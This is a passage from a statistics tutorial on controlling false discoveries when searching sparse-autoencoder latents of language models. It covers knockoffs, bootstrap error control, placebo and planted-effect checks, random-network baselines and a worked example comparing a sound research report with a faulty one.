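Unlike a per-candidate test, knockoffs test whether a latent adds information once all the others are known. A latent with an exact duplicate adds none, so knockoffs should select neither latent A nor latent B from the opening example. This hypothesis is closer to that of a joint probe coefficient, but testing it requires neither a linear model nor sparsity. The researcher must instead know the joint distribution of the activations.

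### The sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar analyzed the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, using 4,096 sentences and a target FDR of 10%, and selected the 129 with a W of at least 0.158. By the formula above, at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on generating knockoffs from the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents, but a normal distribution poorly describes latents that are usually zero. The third-ranked latent fires on only 5.2% of sentences. A latent's activation is never negative, yet this one's reported average activation implies that a normal knockoff with the same mean and variance would be negative on at least 40% of sentences.

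Such a mismatch can produce false discoveries however many sentences there are. In an earlier example, latent A had activations 0, 1 and 2 on three equally common kinds of text, the label was 1 whenever A was active, and latent B was 1 only on the second kind. A determines both B and the label, so B adds no information once A is known. A linear probe still gives B a weight of 0.5, because the effect of A on the label is non-linear. A and B are uncorrelated, so the normal knockoff of B is pure noise and gets a weight near zero. W is then about 0.5 in every large sample, and the method reports B. A correct knockoff would have the same non-linear relation to A as B does, so it would be identical to B and equally likely to get the weight.

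Enkhbayar's further evidence that the 129 latents are real is weak. The average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average |W| of the rest, but sorting creates part of this gap, since the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also reports 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences for the probe on the 512 latents and their knockoffs, but least squares without a penalty would reach about 72% on 4,096 random labels with that many columns.

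Knockoffs are random, so a second run on the same data would give a somewhat different list. Enkhbayar used a single seed, so we don't know how many of the 129 would reappear. Running the method with several seeds would take less effort than collecting more labels.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the 383 unselected latents, 75% of those tested, are noise or spurious. A latent may go unselected because its effect is small or because another latent carries the same information. The unselected latents have an average W of 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero if they are independent, even though selection removed the highest values. Either some of them carry signal, or the normal knockoffs systematically favour the originals. Unrelated latents produce negative W values by chance, and the method relies on these values to estimate its errors, so Enkhbayar is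 wrong to suggest that the latents with very negative W are "actively misleading".

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Error rate it limits | Quantity tested | Main assumptions | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the maximum | FWER | Per-candidate effects or average attributions | Independent texts, tails not too heavy, large n | For all candidates |
| Bootstrap of the k-th largest statistic | k-FWER | The same | The same, with a small fixed k | For all candidates, of which up to k − 1 may miss |
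| Augmentation | Chance that the share of false reports exceeds γ | The same | The same | None of its own |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | FDR | Whatever the p-values test | Accurate p-values; independence or positive dependence, unless corrected | None of its own |
| False-coverage-adjusted intervals | False coverage rate | Any quantity with an ordinary interval | Accurate individual intervals; independence or positive dependence | For selected candidates only |
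| Knockoffs | FDR | Whether a latent adds information about the label, given all the others | Known joint distribution of the activations | None |

For a published list from a few hundred texts, the bootstrap with k = 5 seems best if the researcher expects at least a few dozen discoveries. It accounts for overlapping latents, and its limit on false discoveries still holds when readers pick out the latents that interest them. If only a handful of latents are likely to be real, k = 1 is better, since four false discoveries could make up most of the list. Benjamini-Hochberg is sensible for deciding which latents to ablate next, because the ablations will expose many of its false discoveries. Knockoffs would suit questions about redundancy, but only if the researcher had a much better model than a normal distribution for how latents fire together.

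## Testing the procedure where the answer is known, and writing the report

The theorems guarantee almost nothing at 500 texts, but a researcher can measure error rates directly on datasets where the true effects are known. Building these datasets from the saved activations takes little work.

### Placebo labels

A placebo label is assigned at random, so every discovery about it is false.

1. Keep all the activations and shuffle the labels among documents. If all prompts from one template share a label, shuffle among templates instead.
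2. Rerun the whole pipeline on the shuffled labels, including exclusions, any choice of layer or pooling rule, standard errors, the bootstrap and the reporting rule.
3. Record whether the pipeline reports anything. (For the k-FWER with k = 5, record whether it reports five or more candidates.)
4. Repeat 500 times. The share of runs with a report estimates the familywise error rate.

A permutation test uses such shuffles to set the critical value. Here they check a critical value that the bootstrap has already set.

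If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95/500) = 0.0097, or about one percentage point. A valid procedure will usually make a false report in 16 to 34 of the 500 runs. Five hundred runs are enough to detect the error rate of over 20% that can occur with 50 positive and 450 negative documents, but not to distinguish 5% from 6%. Running 2,000 would halve the standard error. Because all the runs share the same documents, the standard error does not include the variation between one sample of documents and another.

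With 10,000 latents and 1,000 bootstrap draws per run, 500 runs need about 2.5 trillion multiplications. A laptop can do these in minutes, without running the language model again.

The test would be nearly useless if it reran only the last step. In the earlier example with 156 combinations of layer, pooling rule and dictionary, rerunning only the reported combination would show an error rate of 5%, although the full search produces a false report almost every time. If the researcher chose the layer by looking at plots, a program can't repeat that choice, so the placebo test can't measure its effect.

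Shuffling labels in the wrong unit can hide the error that the test should find. If all prompts from a template share a label, shuffling labels among individual prompts means they no longer do. A standard error that wrongly treats the prompts as independent is then correct in the placebo runs, so the pipeline passes the test despite the error.

Shuffling also removes confounding, so the placebo test can't warn about a neuron that differs between the real classes only because of document length.

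### Why passing the placebo test is not enough

With placebo labels, no candidate has an effect. Statisticians call error control in this situation weak control. Strong control means that the procedure controls errors no matter which candidates have real effects. Some procedures provide only weak control.

For example, suppose a researcher first runs an exact permutation test of whether any latent is related to the label. If the test rejects at the 5% level, the researcher reports every latent with an individual p-value below 0.05. This procedure makes false reports in 5% of placebo runs, as intended. But if one of 10,000 latents has a large real effect, the permutation test will nearly always reject, and the researcher will report about 500 unrelated latents along with the real one.

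Joint probes have a similar problem. With placebo labels, all the true coefficients are zero, which is the sparsest possible case, so the de-sparsified lasso has almost no bias from other candidates. It would pass a placebo test even on data like Zhang and Cheng's, where the intervals failed once 15 coefficients were non-zero.

Per-candidate intervals can fail too. Random assignment gives both classes the same variance and skewness, but a real effect often makes these differ between classes. A pooled standard error can therefore work well on placebo labels and badly on the real ones.

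### Planted effects

To test the intervals when some effects are real, the researcher can add effects of known size to real activations.

1. Compute activations for a large pool of unlabelled documents, say 20,000, and treat the pool as the population.
2. Choose 100 latents with a range of firing rates to receive effects.
3. Draw 500 documents from the pool and label half of them positive at random.
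4. Set each chosen latent to zero in all the negative documents. The true difference in its firing rate is then its firing rate in the pool. (Setting it to zero in a random half of the negative documents gives an effect half as large.)
5. Run the whole pipeline. Record whether all the intervals contain the true differences, how many planted effects it finds, and whether it reports any other latent.
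6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 500 times.

The results are estimates of simultaneous coverage, power and the familywise error rate when some effects are real.

Adding a constant to a latent's activation in every positive document would be simpler, but it measures only power. The constant moves the estimate and the true value by the same amount and leaves the centred contributions unchanged, so each interval covers the planted effect in exactly the datasets where it would have covered zero without the constant.

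Setting latents to zero is a more demanding test. Suppose the 100 chosen latents each fire in 4% of documents. With placebo labels alone, these latents almost never cause a false report, because a latent needs about 20 firings, all in one class, to reach a critical value of 4.56. After planting, each fires in about ten of the 250 positive documents and in no negative ones. If a latent fires in only one or two positive documents, its interval ends below the true difference of 4 percentage points. This happens with probability 0.24%, nearly 500 times the Bonferroni allowance for one of 10,000 candidates. If the latents are independent, at least one of the 100 intervals misses in about 21% of datasets, although the same pipeline passed the placebo test. A minimum count of 20 firings would solve the problem by excluding nearly all these latents.

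For a joint probe, the researcher should instead keep the activations unchanged and generate labels from them with known coefficients. Repeating this with 3, 10, 30 and 100 non-zero coefficients shows where coverage starts to fall.

Average attributions have no labels to shuffle, so the researcher can instead compute attributions on a large pool of prompts, subtract each latent's pool average so that every true value is zero, and draw samples of 500 prompts. This preserves the skewness and the rare extreme prompts, though only those in the pool.

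In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) used simulations with known true values to test a method of evaluating AI models. The method estimates how well each model does on each prompt. It learns representations of models and prompts from many ratings by AI judges, then uses a few human labels to fit the human preferences. The simulations had 10 models and either 100 or 500 prompts, so the simultaneous intervals had to cover 1,000 or 5,000 quantities. Each setting had 100 datasets.

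Intervals that treated the learned representations as exact covered all the true values in 0 to 86% of datasets, depending on the setting. A bootstrap that refitted both stages in every draw raised this coverage to between 90 and 99% in five of the six settings, with intervals 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. In the sixth, with 500 prompts and 500 human labels, coverage was only 64%. The standard error of that figure, from 100 datasets, is about 5 percentage points, so the failure is not simulation noise. Ordinary intervals for single quantities, built from the same bootstrap, covered the true value 93 to 99% of the time in all six settings. Checking intervals individually would therefore have missed the failure, so a test of simultaneous intervals has to count the datasets in which every interval covers its true value.

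### The same analysis on a random network

A researcher can also keep the documents and the real labels, replace the trained model with one that has the same architecture but random weights, and repeat the analysis. This works directly for neurons, but for latents the researcher also has to train a new autoencoder on the random network, because one trained on the original model would not fit the random network's activations.

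Researchers ran tests of this kind before sparse autoencoders became a common tool for studying language models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared explanations of image classifiers trained on true labels with those of classifiers trained on random labels. One popular method still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the labels were random.

The random network is central to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025. In one demonstration, they correlated the principal components of each layer of a random BERT model with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and many correlations had p-values below 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, to imitate the original salmon study, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

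Their harder cases involve effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. To test for this, they repeat the analysis on B random networks and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b: T_b \ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where T is the result for the trained network, such as probe accuracy, and T_b is the result for random network b. The test is valid for any B, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so it takes at least 19 random networks to reach 0.05.

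They applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for the first two.

- For sentiment in 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted the label much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- For the locations of places, the final layers of Pythia-160M exceeded the random baseline by about 25 standard deviations.

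Heap, Lawson and colleagues obtained a similar result for autoencoder latents in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They fitted autoencoders to trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used the description to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for these judgements were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell close to chance only when fresh random noise replaced every token's embedding, so that the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

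These detections need not all be false positives, because a random network is still a fixed function of its input. If some words are more common in toxic comments, and a random neuron happens to respond to those words, its average activation does differ between the classes. The difference will reappear in new comments, and a correct interval should exclude zero. Heap and colleagues also point out that text has a sparse structure, which random layers may preserve or even amplify, so an autoencoder might be faithfully describing the random network's simple computation. In their data, latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while latents from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

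Placebo labels can distinguish the two explanations. If the analysis reports latents in a random network when it uses the real labels, but makes false reports in only about 5% of placebo runs on the same network, the statistics are probably working and the activations carry information about the text. If it also reports too many latents with placebo labels, the statistical procedure is faulty.

The conclusion from a comparison with a random network depends on what the researcher randomises. The next table lists options that Heap and colleagues used and others that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

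| Randomised part | What remains | What a larger effect in the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The words in each document and their order | Training contributed to the effect |
| All weights except the token embeddings | The same, plus what the embeddings learned | The layers after the embeddings contributed |
| One block of layers | Whatever the other layers compute | That block contributed |
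| The input embeddings, with new noise for every token | Document length and the trained weights | The effect depends on the words, not just on length |
| The basis, by a random rotation of one layer's activations | All linear information in the layer | Single neurons matter more than arbitrary directions |

These comparisons apply to the whole search, not to individual latents, because a given latent in one dictionary (say, latent 2,114) has no counterpart in the dictionary of a random network. The researcher can compare the number of reported latents or the largest effect, but a small p-value from either comparison does not identify which latents reflect training.

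Méloux and colleagues argue that false positives are a symptom of a deeper problem. They distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail.

1. The estimate is noisy, or the analysis lacks a correction for multiple comparisons.
2. No explanation of the chosen kind fits the model well.
3. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. The analysis measures something different from what the author claims.

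They consider the third the most fundamental. In their smallest example, two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only the first component reproduces the output exactly, as does one containing only the second. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these circuits, but if the researcher can set either component to 1 by itself, only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

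Simultaneous intervals address only the first kind of failure. Random networks help with the fourth, in which an author presents information already in the text as something the model learned.

### A model report for an invented search

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know which latents in layer 12 of a language model are associated with toxic comments on a web forum. The data and simulation results are also invented. The table shows two ways of reporting the search.

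| Item | Sound report | Faulty report |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | All 16,384 latents of one published autoencoder for layer 12, chosen before anyone saw the labels | "Layer 12, where the signal was clearest", after trying six layers |
| Unit | One comment per author and thread; 250 toxic comments and 250 others | 100,000 tokens from 500 comments |
| Exclusions | Latents that fire in fewer than 20 of the 500 comments, whatever the label; 6,000 remain | Latents that fire in fewer than five toxic comments |
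| Statistic | Difference in the share of comments in which the latent fires, with a separate variance for each class | Difference in mean activation between toxic and other tokens |
| Critical value | 4.35 (4.30 from 10,000 bootstrap draws, plus 0.05 because the standard errors are estimates) | 3.02, the Bonferroni value for the 20 latents with the largest differences |
| Intervals | For all 6,000 latents | None |
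| Placebo labels | False reports in 22 of 500 runs (4.4%, standard error 0.9 points), with labels shuffled among comments | One run with labels shuffled among tokens; no reports |
| Planted effects | All intervals correct in 94.6% of 500 runs; a rise in firing rate from 10% to 25% found 56% of the time | Not tested |
| Random network | Five latents reported on one random network with its own autoencoder | Not tested |
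| Latents reported | 3 | 17 |

The sound report then gives the estimates for the three latents.

| Latent | Fires in toxic comments | Fires in other comments | Difference, in percentage points | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,114 | 110 of 250 | 30 of 250 | 32 | 16 to 48 |
| 9,027 | 62 of 250 | 20 of 250 | 17 | 3 to 31 |
| 5,480 | 25 of 250 | 75 of 250 | −20 | −35 to −5 |

Its claim reads as follows:

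> Three of the 6,000 latents tested fire at different rates in toxic and non-toxic comments on this forum. With approximately 95% confidence, all 6,000 intervals contain the true differences. For each of the other 5,997, the two firing rates differ by no more than 33 percentage points. We did not test the 10,384 rarer latents or other layers. The analysis does not show that the model uses the three latents, or that they result from training.

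The 33 points come from the interval that extends furthest from zero among the unreported latents. This is a weak bound, but it is the strongest that 500 comments support here. The last sentence of the claim is needed because the researcher ablated nothing and the same analysis found latents in a random network. The word "approximately" is needed because the bootstrap is exact only asymptotically, and the simulations check it only for the effects that the researcher planted.

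The faulty report claims instead:

> The model uses 17 toxicity features. The remaining latents are unrelated to toxicity.

It has at least eight faults.

1. **The list omits five layers.** The search covered six layers of 16,384 latents each, or 98,304 candidates, for which the Bonferroni critical value is about 5.0.
2. **The correction covers only the finalists.** Even with correct standard errors, about 15 of 6,000 unrelated latents would exceed 3.02 by chance, so a list of 17 is hardly surprising.
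3. **Tokens are not independent examples.** Treating them as independent can make the standard errors several times too small.
4. **The exclusion rule uses the labels.** It favours latents that happened to fire in toxic comments.
5. **There are no intervals.** Readers can't judge whether any of the 17 differences is large enough to matter.
6. **The placebo test has one run and the wrong unit.** Even if the procedure made false reports half the time, a single run would find nothing half the time. Shuffling among tokens also hides the dependence within comments.
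7. **"Uses" is a causal claim.** An association can't support it, and the researcher would need to ablate the latents on new prompts.
8. **"Unrelated" treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect.** Some of the remaining latents may have real effects too small to detect, and the exclusion rule removed others before the test.

Writing down the candidate list, the unit, the exclusions and the error rate before seeing the labels would have prevented most of these faults. Carlson notes that a search over a published autoencoder involves few choices, such as which autoencoder to use, and that these are easy to preregister.
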